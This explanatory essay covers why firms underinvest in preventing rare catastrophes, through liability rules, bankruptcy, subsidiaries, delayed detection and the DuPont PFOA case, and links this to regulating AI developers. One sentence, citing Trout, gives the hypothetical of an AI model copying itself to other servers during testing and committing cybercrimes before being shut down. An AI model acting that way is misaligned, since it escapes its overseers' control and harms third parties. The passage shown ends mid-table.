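# Why firms underinvest in preventing rare catastrophes, and what this implies for regulating AI developers

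## When does it pay a firm not to prevent a disaster?

Firms that run dangerous operations have to decide how much to spend on preventing accidents. This decision is hardest to get right for rare catastrophic harm, which is very unlikely in any one year but very large when it happens, such as a reactor meltdown or a major oil spill. A firm may make more money by skipping precautions against such an event, even when society as a whole would gain from them, because other people would bear most of the damage. Economists and lawyers have studied this problem since the late 1960s, mostly for factories, drivers and polluters. It is now also relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

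### The basic sum

Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm to the people around it. The owner can take precautions by spending money or time, or by giving up output, to make an accident less likely or less severe. Precautions that cost $40 million a year would cut the yearly chance to 0.2%. Expected harm (the probability multiplied by the damage) would then fall from $100 million a year to $20 million. This $80 million reduction is twice the cost of the precautions, so they are worth taking for society as a whole.

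If the firm is certain to pay for all the harm immediately, its calculation matches society's and it buys the precautions. Suppose instead it thinks there is only a 40% chance it will ever have to pay. Its expected penalty, the amount it would owe multiplied by the probability of having to pay, is then $4 billion per accident. The precautions now save the firm $32 million a year but still cost $40 million, so it is $8 million a year better off without them. Its neighbours, meanwhile, bear an extra $48 million a year in expected uncompensated losses. The firm can make this choice without anyone there being reckless or wrong about the risk.

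In general, a precaution benefits society if it costs less than the reduction in the probability of disaster times the harm a disaster would cause. It benefits the firm only if it costs less than that same reduction times the penalty the firm expects if a disaster happens. The firm won't buy a precaution whose cost falls between those two amounts, even though society would benefit from it. For this plant, the firm breaks even when the expected penalty is $5 billion, half the harm.

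| Expected penalty per accident | Yearly saving to the firm from precautions | Firm's yearly gain from buying them |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $80 million | $40 million |
| $6 billion | $48 million | $8 million |
| $5 billion | $40 million | nothing |
| $4 billion | $32 million | −$8 million |
| $1 billion | $8 million | −$32 million |

The rarity of accidents also makes it hard for outsiders to judge a firm's decision about precautions. A plant without them has about a 90% chance of running for ten years with no accident, and by then its owner will have saved $400 million. For most of those years, the plant will look better managed than one that has them.

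The harm that the firm leaves out of its calculation is an externality, because it falls on people who have no part in the firm's decisions. Liability law is one way to make the firm count that harm, by requiring it to pay compensation.

### Two rules for who pays

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable precautions. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the courts consider reasonable, but it then pays for all the harm the accident caused. Negligence is the dominant rule (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*), and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

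In theory, strict liability and negligence both lead the firm to take the right level of care. Shavell credits this result to J. P. Brown's 1973 work. Under strict liability, the plant's owner compares the $40 million cost of precautions with the $80 million they take off its expected bill. Under negligence, a court that did the calculation correctly would treat those precautions as the standard of due care. An owner who took them would owe nothing even if the plant blew up, while an owner who didn't would face a 1% chance of a $10 billion judgment. The owner therefore compares $40 million with an expected bill of $100 million. This means negligence works with a somewhat smaller penalty than strict liability does. The owner still buys the precautions if the penalty a careless firm can expect after an explosion is above $4 billion, whereas strict liability requires an expected penalty above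 $5 billion.

That advantage depends on a very well-informed court. Under strict liability the court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it also has to work out what the best precautions would have been and establish what the firm actually did, which is hard when only the plant's own engineers understand it.

Under a negligence rule, a careful owner also never pays for the $20 million a year of expected harm that the plant imposes even with the precautions in place. Suppose the plant clears $15 million a year after its safety spending. It would close under strict liability, but under negligence it stays open, although it does more expected damage than it earns. Whether to operate is a choice about what Shavell calls the level of activity, as opposed to the level of care. The gap between the rules grows with the expected harm that remains after precautions. Shavell (2008), in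 *Liability for Accidents*, a dictionary entry with the same title as the survey, extends the point to anything a court would struggle to write into a standard of care, such as research and development. A firm can run an old process without being negligent even if it never looked for a safer one.

### Why outsiders get less protection than customers

Markets can also give a firm a reason to prevent a disaster, if the people at risk are its customers. If the $10 billion of harm would fall on the buyers of the plant's product, and they knew the odds, they would count the expected loss as part of the price and pay $80 million a year less for the unprotected plant's output. The owner would then buy the precautions even without the threat of a lawsuit.

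This is Shavell's result for fully informed customers, and it weakens quickly as they know less. If they know only the average risk across the industry, a firm that spends $40 million on safety can't charge more for its product, so without liability no firm in his model takes any care. Some customers also underestimate the average risk and therefore buy too much of the product.

Outsiders, unlike customers, can't put pressure on a firm by refusing to buy from it. In principle, the firm's neighbours could jointly pay it to be careful, but *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance*, an article from the *Cato Journal*, points out that the cost of arranging such contracts among many scattered victims may be prohibitive. Some of them also won't know that they are exposed.

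Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes the same distinction between accidents to customers and accidents to third parties, and finds market discipline weakest for catastrophes that strike third parties. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest in the argument's implications.) His examples are a core meltdown, a large oil spill, and an AI model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Trout also accepts that customers don't always get safe products. Where safety research is a large up-front cost, more competition leaves each firm with fewer sales over which to recover it, so firms do less of it.

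Reputation may not fill the gap, because evidence on pollution suggests that a firm which harms outsiders loses roughly what the law takes from it, and little more because customers or investors turn away. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies which broke environmental law lost about as much market value as they had to spend on fines, damages and clean-up. The loss should have been clearly larger if customers or business partners had stopped dealing with them. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and found that the average reputational penalty was again statistically insignificant in more recent cases. These are averages over violations of every size, so they don't rule out a real reputational loss after a famous disaster.

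### Deterrence as a price

The modern practice of weighing a penalty by its probability comes from Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, which treats lawbreaking as a choice, in which people offend when the gain is worth more to them than the punishment they expect. The public can change that calculation by spending more on police and courts, which raises the chance of conviction, or by changing the size or form of the punishment. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that crime harms society and fighting it costs money, so the best policy minimises the total loss from both, which leaves some crime in place.

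The same arithmetic applies even if the plant is entirely lawful. A government that wants the owner to face an expected penalty of $5 billion can impose a $5 billion fine with certainty, or a $10 billion fine with a 50% chance. The second option costs the government less, because investigators cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. This approach is limited for catastrophes because it works only if the firm can pay the larger fine, and $10 billion is already more than many firms own.

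### Liability after harm or regulation before it

Penalties of this kind all arrive after the accident. A government could instead order the owner to install the $40 million precautions as a condition of running the plant. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a journal in 1984, named four considerations that decide between the two approaches:

- Who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which is sensible if the firm understands its plant better than any official does. If the official knows more, that is a reason to regulate.
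- Whether the firm could pay for the harm. A threat to take $10 billion from a firm that doesn't have it is a weak threat, whereas a safety rule binds rich and poor firms alike.
- Whether the firm would face a lawsuit at all. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or each may have lost too little to bother.
- What each system costs to run. Courts have work to do only when harm occurs, while inspectors have to turn up every year.

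Shavell judged that existing practice broadly follows these considerations, since it leaves ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulates serious hazards to health or the environment.

Few firms could pay for the harm from a rare catastrophe, which favours regulation over liability. But *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues that rarity favours liability, because writing and enforcing rules is slow and expensive, so the courts may be the cheaper way to deal with very unlikely events. For the plant in the example, regulation still seems clearly worthwhile. An inspectorate that cost $5 million a year for this one site would be worth having if the owner would otherwise skip precautions with a net value of $40 million. The argument from cost is stronger for a hazard spread over thousands of small sites, because each would need its own inspection.

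Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put most of this into a formal model. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. Society wants to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

The firm has assets *y*, and victims who suffer harm sue with probability *q*. Under strict liability it minimises

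*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min{*h*, *y*},

where min{*h*, *y*} is whichever is smaller, the harm or everything the firm owns. Unless *q* is 1 and the assets cover the harm, the firm spends too little. Past the point where harm exceeds assets, a worse possible disaster doesn't make it any more careful.

The regulator in the model has a different weakness. It can't see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard for all of them, and the best single standard is the one that suits a firm of average risk. Suppose the standard requires the $40 million precautions. At a plant that could do only $2 billion of harm, they save $16 million a year, so requiring them wastes $24 million. They save far more than they cost at a plant that could do $50 billion of harm, where society would probably want much more precaution than the rule requires.

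Shavell usually recommends combining regulation with liability. The regulator sets a minimum standard somewhat lower than it would without liability, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But if lawsuits are unlikely enough, or firms' assets small enough compared with the harm, no firm does more than the rule requires, and the regulator should set the standard as if there were no liability. Shavell also considers the case where firms underestimate a danger that the regulator sees clearly, which is a further reason to regulate. His model doesn't establish whether firms or the regulator know more in a given industry, and much of the debate over real safety rules is about that.

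### Too much precaution, and too little

Once the plant's owner has bought the precautions, $20 million a year of expected harm remains. Removing the danger entirely would be worth at most that much, so a further measure that did so for $30 million a year would be a waste. An article in *Regulation*, a magazine of the free-market Cato Institute, states the general principle that government should correct market failures that upset the balance between risk reduction and cost, and shouldn't try to eliminate risk. Liability can also lead firms to take too much care. Courts sometimes misjudge how careful a firm was, and Shavell shows that a firm may respond by taking more care than the standard asks for, because the extra care costs little compared with a wrong verdict.

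With rare catastrophes, the bigger worry is that the firm counts too little of the harm. A firm that owns $3 billion can't lose $10 billion, so it treats a $10 billion disaster as a $3 billion one. Harm may take decades to appear, or nobody may ever trace it to the plant, so the firm pays late or not at all. The managers who decide may benefit from this year's saving and leave before the accident. Finally, the law may cap what the firm owes. With a cap of $1 billion, even a rich, well-run firm that was certain to be sued would weigh $40 million of precautions against an expected saving of $8 million.

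## How does bankruptcy limit what a firm can lose?

A company that owes more than it owns can file for bankruptcy, and the people it harmed then share what is left with its other creditors. The shareholders lose what they invested, but they normally don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. A firm is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for all the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects a firm's choices before an accident. In its example, someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

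Suppose the plant in the earlier example, which has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm, belongs to a firm worth $2 billion that would certainly be sued after an accident. Precautions costing $40 million would cut the chance to 0.2%. Because the firm can lose at most $2 billion, it expects to lose $20 million a year without the precautions and $4 million with them. The precautions would save it only $16 million, so it declines to spend $40 million on them. Its neighbours then bear an extra $64 million a year in expected losses for which nobody will compensate them.

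Raising the fine doesn't change this, because the firm loses $2 billion whether a court orders it to pay $10 billion or $100 billion. Becker's cheaper option, a larger fine imposed less often, therefore doesn't work here. If this firm had only a 50% chance of having to pay, its expected penalty would be $1 billion, and no fine could raise it to $2 billion.

The firm also has no reason to make a disaster smaller. Equipment that cut the damage from $10 billion to $5 billion would reduce the neighbours' expected harm by $50 million a year, but it would be worth nothing to the firm, which loses everything either way.

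In Shavell's model, firms with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets. The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. At this plant, negligence works only if the expected penalty is above $4 billion, while strict liability needs one above $5 billion. A firm worth $4.5 billion would therefore buy the precautions only under negligence, and the firm worth $2 billion would refuse them under both rules.

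Shavell also shows that judgment-proof firms take on too many dangerous activities. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In the running example, society gains from the plant only if it earns more than $60 million a year before safety and accident costs ($40 million for the precautions and $20 million for the remaining harm). The $2 billion firm will run it without precautions if it earns more than $20 million. If a regulator required the precautions, that threshold would rise to only $44 million, so some plants that do more harm than good would still operate.

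Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance either. Without the precautions, fairly priced cover for the full $10 billion would cost $100 million a year, and $80 million of that would pay for losses the firm would not have borne anyway. Even if the insurer cut the premium to $20 million for a plant with the precautions, the firm would spend $60 million a year on the premium and precautions together to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. Shavell finds that a firm which cares only about its average return never buys cover in this position. A firm that dislikes risk may buy it, but only if its assets are above a certain level.

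### Safety spending that creditors would otherwise have taken

Shavell's model treats care as effort, such as paying attention, which doesn't reduce the money available to victims. He says in a note that spending on care would reduce it, but that the effect isn't important. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) showed that this effect can change the result, and that a firm that might go bankrupt may take either too little care or too much. After an accident, creditors can't take money the firm has already spent on safety, so they bear part of the cost of that spending.

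Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple version. As before, let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident and *y* the firm's assets, which are too small to cover the harm. In Shavell's model the firm minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*,

while in Beard's it minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × (*y* − *x*).

If an accident would bankrupt a firm, each extra dollar it spends on care leaves it a dollar less to hand over afterward. An accident happens with probability *p*(*x*), so the expected cost of that dollar to the firm is 1 − *p*(*x*). If the chance of an accident is 40%, a dollar of safety costs the firm 60 cents. With a discount that large, a firm whose assets fall somewhat short of the harm may spend more on safety than society would want.

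If the chance of an accident is 1%, a dollar spent on precautions effectively costs the firm 99 cents. For the $2 billion firm, the discount on $40 million of precautions is worth only about $80,000 a year, because the chance of an accident with them in place is 0.2%. The discount would have to be worth $24 million for the firm to take them. At a 1% risk, the firm would spend too much on precautions only if its remaining assets came within about 1% of the harm. There is no discount if the firm would otherwise have paid the money to its shareholders, because creditors would probably not have received it anyway. Shavell's simpler model is therefore accurate enough for rare catastrophes.

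### The Lac-Mégantic rail disaster

In July 2013 an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. The railway, the Montreal, Maine and Atlantic, had C$25 million of liability insurance. Early estimates put the cost of the clean-up alone at more than C$200 million, and the company filed for bankruptcy in August. A later settlement provided more than C$400 million, mostly from other companies connected with the shipment.

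The shortfall doesn't prove that the railway would have been more careful with more to lose. Testing that requires comparing how similar firms behaved before and after a change in how much they could lose.

### When Texas made oil drillers insure

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a change of this kind among oil and gas producers in Texas. In June 2001 the state passed a law requiring them to buy private insurance for environmental damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based premiums on each driller's ability to pay and safety record, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research. If small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to limit their losses, they would have to change the most.

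The rule took effect in March 2002 and applied to each firm from its next annual licence renewal. The regulator assigned the renewal months and firms couldn't change them, so Boomhower could compare the output, in the same month, of firms already under the rule and firms not yet under it. Most of the producers were tiny, with four-fifths having yearly revenue below about $1.05 million, according to the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*.

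| Measure | Smaller firms | Largest fifth of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share leaving the industry, year before the rule and year it took effect | 16.5% to 28.3% (smallest fifth) | 7.0% to 7.1% |
| Share of leases changing operator, adjacent years and year the rule took effect | 9.0% to 15.6% (smallest three-fifths) | 8.9% to 8.6% |
| Orphan wells per lease among departing firms, before and after | 0.089 to 0.029 (smallest four-fifths) | 0.017 to 0.010 (change not statistically significant) |

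An orphan well is one whose operator has left without sealing it, which can let oil, brine and methane escape. Boomhower weighted each departing firm by the number of leases it had operated and found that orphan wells per lease fell by 65%. Oil and gas output at the smallest 80% of firms fell by only about 5%.

Violations of water protection rules fell by 22–24%. The American Economic Association reports that small drillers accounted for this drop, while large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by about 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The estimate is 51% when Boomhower uses Louisiana, which had no such rule change, as a comparison.

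The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on departures, because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms and had to use statewide totals. Something else in Texas around 2001 could explain part of the drop. Boomhower checked the regulator's other rule changes in 2001 and 2002 and judged that they were mainly procedural and unlikely to have reduced blowouts.

The improvement came partly from firms taking more care and partly from the worst ones leaving, with most of their production moving to larger companies that had better records. This fits Shavell's prediction that judgment-proof firms both take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity. An insurance requirement may work less well in industries where insurers can't observe how careful a firm is. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that the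 requirement tends to improve incentives when they can. The Texas drillers were also much smaller than the firms that run reactors or chemical works, and their accidents were common enough to count. The study supports the mechanism, but it doesn't measure how much more a large company would spend to prevent a rare disaster.

### Arranging to have little to lose

Owners can choose how much money to keep in the company that runs the dangerous plant. A firm worth $6 billion would buy the precautions, because they save it $48 million a year. If it first pays out $3 billion in dividends, the precautions save it only $24 million a year, and it no longer buys them. Borrowing can have a similar effect, because the firm can pass the borrowed money on to its shareholders, and a lender that takes the plant as security is usually paid before accident victims. Courts can reverse some payments a company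 makes when already insolvent, but a dividend that a healthy company paid years before an accident is much harder to recover.

The firm can also keep its $6 billion and put the plant into a subsidiary that owns $1 billion. The subsidiary is legally a separate company, so its parent normally loses only what it invested there, and the precautions now save $8 million a year. Courts sometimes make the parent pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

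Subsidiaries have many uses besides avoiding liability, including saving tax and raising money for risky ventures. Limited liability also has benefits, such as letting people invest in many companies without supervising each one. But Akey and Appel's 2020 working paper, *The Limits of Limited Liability*, cites an older argument that many of these benefits don't apply when the shareholder is a parent company. On this view, courts have a better reason to make parent companies pay than to pursue individual shareholders.

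*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) measured what happened when the US Supreme Court strengthened parent companies' protection from their subsidiaries' liabilities. The case, *United States v. Bestfoods*, concerned Superfund, the law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Some federal appeals courts had held a parent responsible for an insolvent subsidiary's site if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that controlling the subsidiary wasn't enough and that the parent had to have operated the site directly.

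The ruling changed the law in those parts of the country but made less difference where courts already used a narrow test, so Akey and Appel compared plants in the two sets of regions. Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies, and they controlled for differences between parents and between chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the regions where parents gained protection increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5–9% relative to the others.

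These plants also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, while output and employment barely changed. The extra pollution seems to come from less care rather than more production. It was concentrated in the subsidiaries with the weakest finances, where a parent's protection from liability is most likely to matter. This is strong evidence that judgment-proofness affects behaviour at larger companies too, although routine pollution is easier to measure than precautions against a rare explosion. The 5–9% is an average over all the affected plants, many of which could have paid for their own clean-up.

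Cleanup bills can bankrupt large companies as well as small ones. Akey and Appel cite the Superfund claims against the chemical companies Lyondell ($4.8 billion) and Chemtura ($2.1 billion), and against Asarco ($3.6 billion). All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

Companies with more layers of subsidiaries also pollute more. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that one additional layer was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence than the Bestfoods comparison, because companies with dirtier operations may have other reasons to build complicated structures.

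### Passing the danger to someone else

A firm can go further by spinning off the dangerous part of its business as an independent company or hiring a contractor to do the work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that firms have a strong incentive to do this when workers may fall ill many years after exposure, because the eventual damages are large and firms have plenty of time to arrange to avoid liability. They tested the idea with data on small firms entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980. Their book chapter of the same title links changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors.

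We would expect this pattern if large firms were shedding dangerous work, but it is indirect evidence. Small firms may enter an industry because they are cheaper or more specialised, and entry figures don't show why a large firm gave up a task. A firm may also choose to stay small. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) argues that firms which would go bankrupt after a major accident are unlikely to choose either the size or the level of care that is best for society.

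*Liability and organizational choice* (2002) found that the oil industry contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill raised the liability it faced. Its explanation is that a contractor with few assets takes less care, so hiring one can create more liability than it removes. This explanation holds only if the hiring company would still have to pay for some of the contractor's accidents, because otherwise the contractor's carelessness would cost the company nothing.

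Selling an old oil well transfers nearly all of the liability to the buyer. Someone eventually has to seal the well, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, and a buyer that goes bankrupt first will never pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied these sales in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, using data on hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), about 8% of wells change operator in a typical year, and low-value wells tend to go to smaller firms. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed operator were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later.

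Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. Small firms can have lower operating costs and so keep an old well profitable for longer, and wells sold to them are more likely to remain in production. Lower operating costs are a weaker explanation for why idle wells stay unsealed.

The news organisation ProPublica, working with Capital & Main, traced one New Mexico oil field through a long series of owners. Anadarko, now part of a company worth about $50 billion, took over the field in the 1960s. In 2017 the field passed to Remnant Oil Operating, a small company that had started working in the state in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years of arriving. Sealing and cleaning up the wells held by Remnant and a related company could cost the state $67 million. The two companies had set aside about $1.5 million in bonds, which are deposits the government keeps if a driller abandons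 its wells. When the state asked for about $3 million more, they provided less than a tenth of it and kept pumping.

Over their lifetimes these wells had brought in roughly $2 billion, adjusted for inflation. That was enough to pay for the clean-up many times over, but much of the money had presumably gone to earlier owners. The gap is similar across the country. ProPublica found that the 15 states that produce nearly all US oil and gas held $2.7 billion in bonds against an expected clean-up cost of $151.3 billion.

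The energy research institute IEEFA points out that under US federal law, bankruptcy doesn't cancel an oil company's clean-up duties, and that these duties rank high among its debts. That gives the public a better claim on whatever the company still owns, but it doesn't give the company any more assets. If the money has already gone to shareholders or earlier owners, the public still has to pay for most of the clean-up.

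## What happens when harm is discovered late or never?

A firm that could easily pay for all the harm it does may still skip precautions if it expects to pay many years later or thinks nobody will trace the harm to it. At the example plant, $40 million of precautions cut expected harm by $80 million a year. Suppose the firm will certainly pay in full, but only 20 years after the harm. Because it can invest the money in the meantime, a $10 billion bill due in 20 years is equivalent to about $2.6 billion today, at a discount rate of 7% a year. The precautions then save the firm only about $21 million a year, so it doesn't buy them.

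Doubt about whether the firm will pay at all has a similar effect. If it would pay immediately but courts would hold it liable only one time in four, the precautions save it $20 million. If it would pay one time in four and 20 years late, they save it about $5 million. In general, let *h* be the harm, *q* the probability that the firm has to pay, *t* the delay in years and *r* the discount rate. The penalty that counts in the firm's decision is

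*q* × *h* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ.

For this plant, at 7%, a delay of just over ten years is enough to make the precautions unprofitable even if payment is certain.

A firm has too little incentive to prevent harm if it pays long after the victims suffer the loss, because it keeps the money in the meantime. A delay before the harm occurs need not weaken the incentive. If a leak today will make people ill only in 20 years, society may discount the future illness just as the firm discounts the future payment, so a firm that pays when people fall ill faces roughly the right incentive.

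### DuPont's decision in 1984

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (*Harvard Environmental Law Review*, 2026), Shapira and Zingales used thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits to reconstruct a decision of this kind at the American chemical company DuPont. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont's plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, used a chemical called PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the Ohio River, the air and landfills, and it seeped from there into drinking water.

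By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told it about a study in which the fetuses of exposed rats developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. Seven births are too few to prove much, but DuPont's own guidelines treated a rate of one in five as alarming. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit and didn't tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

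In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from around the plant and found PFOA in it. That May the heads of nine business units met at headquarters with the chief toxicologist and other scientific and legal staff. They had three options:

- stop using PFOA;
- keep using it, but install an incinerator to reduce the emissions;
- keep using it without the incinerator.

The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they feared losing a very profitable business. They chose to continue without the incinerator, and production later more than doubled.

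The documents don't show that the executives were sure PFOA was harming the neighbours. The meeting memo records a "consensus" that low-level, long-term exposure was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales object that the memo left out important findings, and note that the executives heard assurances about workers' exposure but apparently none about the community's. They conclude that DuPont was uncertain about the scale of the harm, chose to take the risk, and later chose not to find out more.

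### What the choice was worth to the company

Shapira and Zingales converted the costs and benefits into their value in 1984.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using PFOA until 2013 | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Harm to the health of nearby residents | $369 million |
| DuPont's legal bill, 1997–2017 | about $100 million |
| Building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |

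The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and the six diseases that an independent science panel linked to PFOA in 2012. It values a lost life at $3.6 million in 1984 dollars and leaves out all environmental damage.

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, according to the 1984 memo. The $18.8 million figure is roughly the cost of running it forever. Stopping in 2013 would reduce that to about $15 million, but either amount is much less than the cost of the harm. Nobody in 1984 had the panel's findings, but the incinerator would have been worth building even at a 6% chance that the harm was real, provided it prevented nearly all of the harm.

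DuPont's legal bill came to about $1.14 billion before discounting. In 2005 it settled a class action over drinking water for a reported $107 million and agreed as part of the settlement to fund a health study and medical monitoring worth around $350 million. It also paid $16.5 million that year to settle a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) case over its failure to disclose information. The largest payment, $670 million to settle about 3,500 personal lawsuits, came in 2017, 33 years after the meeting. Shapira and Zingales discounted these payments at 9.8%, the interest rate on US Treasury bills in 1984.

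They equate a $1 billion sanction in 2017 with $100 million in 1984. This simplifies the timing, because DuPont had paid about 40% of the total by 2005. If it had paid the full billion in 2017, the sanction would have been worth about $46 million in 1984.

Suppose the incinerator would have saved DuPont the whole $100 million. Spending $18.8 million on it would have paid off only if DuPont had more than about a 19% chance of being caught and made to pay. Below that, an executive who foresaw the exact bill would still have made more money for shareholders without the incinerator.

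The threshold is sensitive to several assumptions. Interest rates were unusually high in 1984. At a discount rate of 7%, the same legal payments would have been worth about $186 million that year, which would have lowered the threshold. But DuPont had already released PFOA for 33 years, so the incinerator probably couldn't have removed all of its liability. If it had removed only half, the threshold would have been about 38%. The calculation also leaves out any loss of reputation, which would have made the incinerator more attractive. Payments after 2017 make little difference, since another $1 billion in 2026 would add only about $20 million to the 1984 value.

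The timing of the legal bill matters much more. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if it had arrived ten years sooner, it would have been worth $255 million in 1984 and the threshold would have fallen to 7.4%. Courts could get much of the same effect by charging interest from the date of the harm, but most American states cap that interest, and most courts don't compound it.

### The probability the executives had in mind

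No document shows how likely the executives thought they were to be caught, or whether they estimated the odds at all. They did see a legal danger. DuPont insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". But Shapira and Zingales date the phrase to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another, so it is weak evidence of what the people at the 1984 meeting expected.

Shapira and Zingales argue that the perceived chance was almost certainly below 19%, because DuPont's eventual liability depended on four unlikely events:

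- Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, took the first case because of a family connection.
- DuPont's own lawyers had written frank emails without realising that the company's servers kept them and that opponents could demand them in court.
- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a dangerous substance claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
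- Bilott's team spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which gave the science panel its evidence.

If each event had an even chance and they were independent, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

This argument probably understates the chance of being caught. The four events were only one route to detection, and DuPont might have been caught another way, such as by an employee going to the press. It also had to pay before all four had happened, because the first settlements came before the health study. Better evidence that detection was unlikely comes from how much chemical companies were concealing at the time. In 1991 the EPA offered them reduced penalties for reporting risks they had kept quiet about, and it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. An executive in 1984 could reasonably have thought that detection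 was unlikely, but that doesn't show that this was the reason for the decision.

The DuPont case shows that a large, well-regarded company could profit from causing harm, even though preventing it would have cost far less than the damage done. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because standard theory predicts that a firm of its size and reputation would behave well. We can't tell from a single case how often other companies make the same choice.

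### Why lawsuits, regulators and reputation failed together

Lawsuits, regulation and reputation all depend on somebody outside the firm knowing about the harm. When nobody does, they can't make up for one another's failures in the way economists often expect, with victims suing where the regulator is slow and newspapers exposing what both have missed. For decades, almost nobody outside DuPont and 3M knew that PFOA was in the water.

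The first people to sue, a farming family, the Tennants, became suspicious in the mid-1990s because their cattle died after drinking from a creek beside a DuPont landfill. Most residents had no such warning. Someone with kidney cancer couldn't tell that a chemical they had never heard of might have caused it. Lawyers who are paid only if they win also tend to avoid long cases about chemicals that nobody has studied. The Tennants' lawyer, Rob Bilott, drew a salary from a large firm and could keep going for nearly 20 years. In many other cases, companies pay victims extra to keep the evidence confidential, so the next victim has to gather it again.

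Regulators depended on the company for information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left existing chemicals largely alone unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and most of that evidence was in the companies' own files. Companies had to report such evidence, but they could persuade themselves that a risk was not yet substantial. DuPont also reported PFOA under several names, which made the reports harder to connect. DuPont had set a limit of 1 part per billion for the community's exposure. After the Tennants complained, a team that DuPont had appointed jointly with the regulator raised the limit to 150 parts per billion. The state official who signed an agreement with DuPont over PFOA later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to implement it. Congress strengthened the law in 2016, and the EPA must now assess older chemicals as well as new ones.

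The people who made the decision suffered little reputational damage because the news came out so late. National newspapers began covering PFOA seriously in 2003, using documents from the lawsuits. By then 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news databases for the executives named in the documents and found coverage of only one of them, the chief medical officer, whose department had favoured stopping. Local newspapers were closer to the story but relied heavily on DuPont's advertising.

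Once the court documents were public, each kind of pressure made the others stronger. Bilott sent evidence to the EPA, the press reported it, and more victims came forward.

### How a heavier penalty can encourage concealment

If a firm pays for only one disaster in four, multiplying the penalty by four would in theory restore its incentive to be careful. This assumes that the firm can't change its chance of being caught. If it can, a heavier penalty also gives it more reason to conceal harm.

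Suppose the harm at the example plant is a slow leak, and the owner has a 40% chance of paying for it. The owner could cut that chance to 10% by spending $32 million a year on concealment, for instance by avoiding tests and settling early claims in secret.

| Owner's choice | Yearly cost with a $10 billion penalty | Yearly cost with a $20 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $40 million | $80 million |
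| Buy the precautions | $48 million | $56 million |
| Conceal the harm | $42 million | $52 million |

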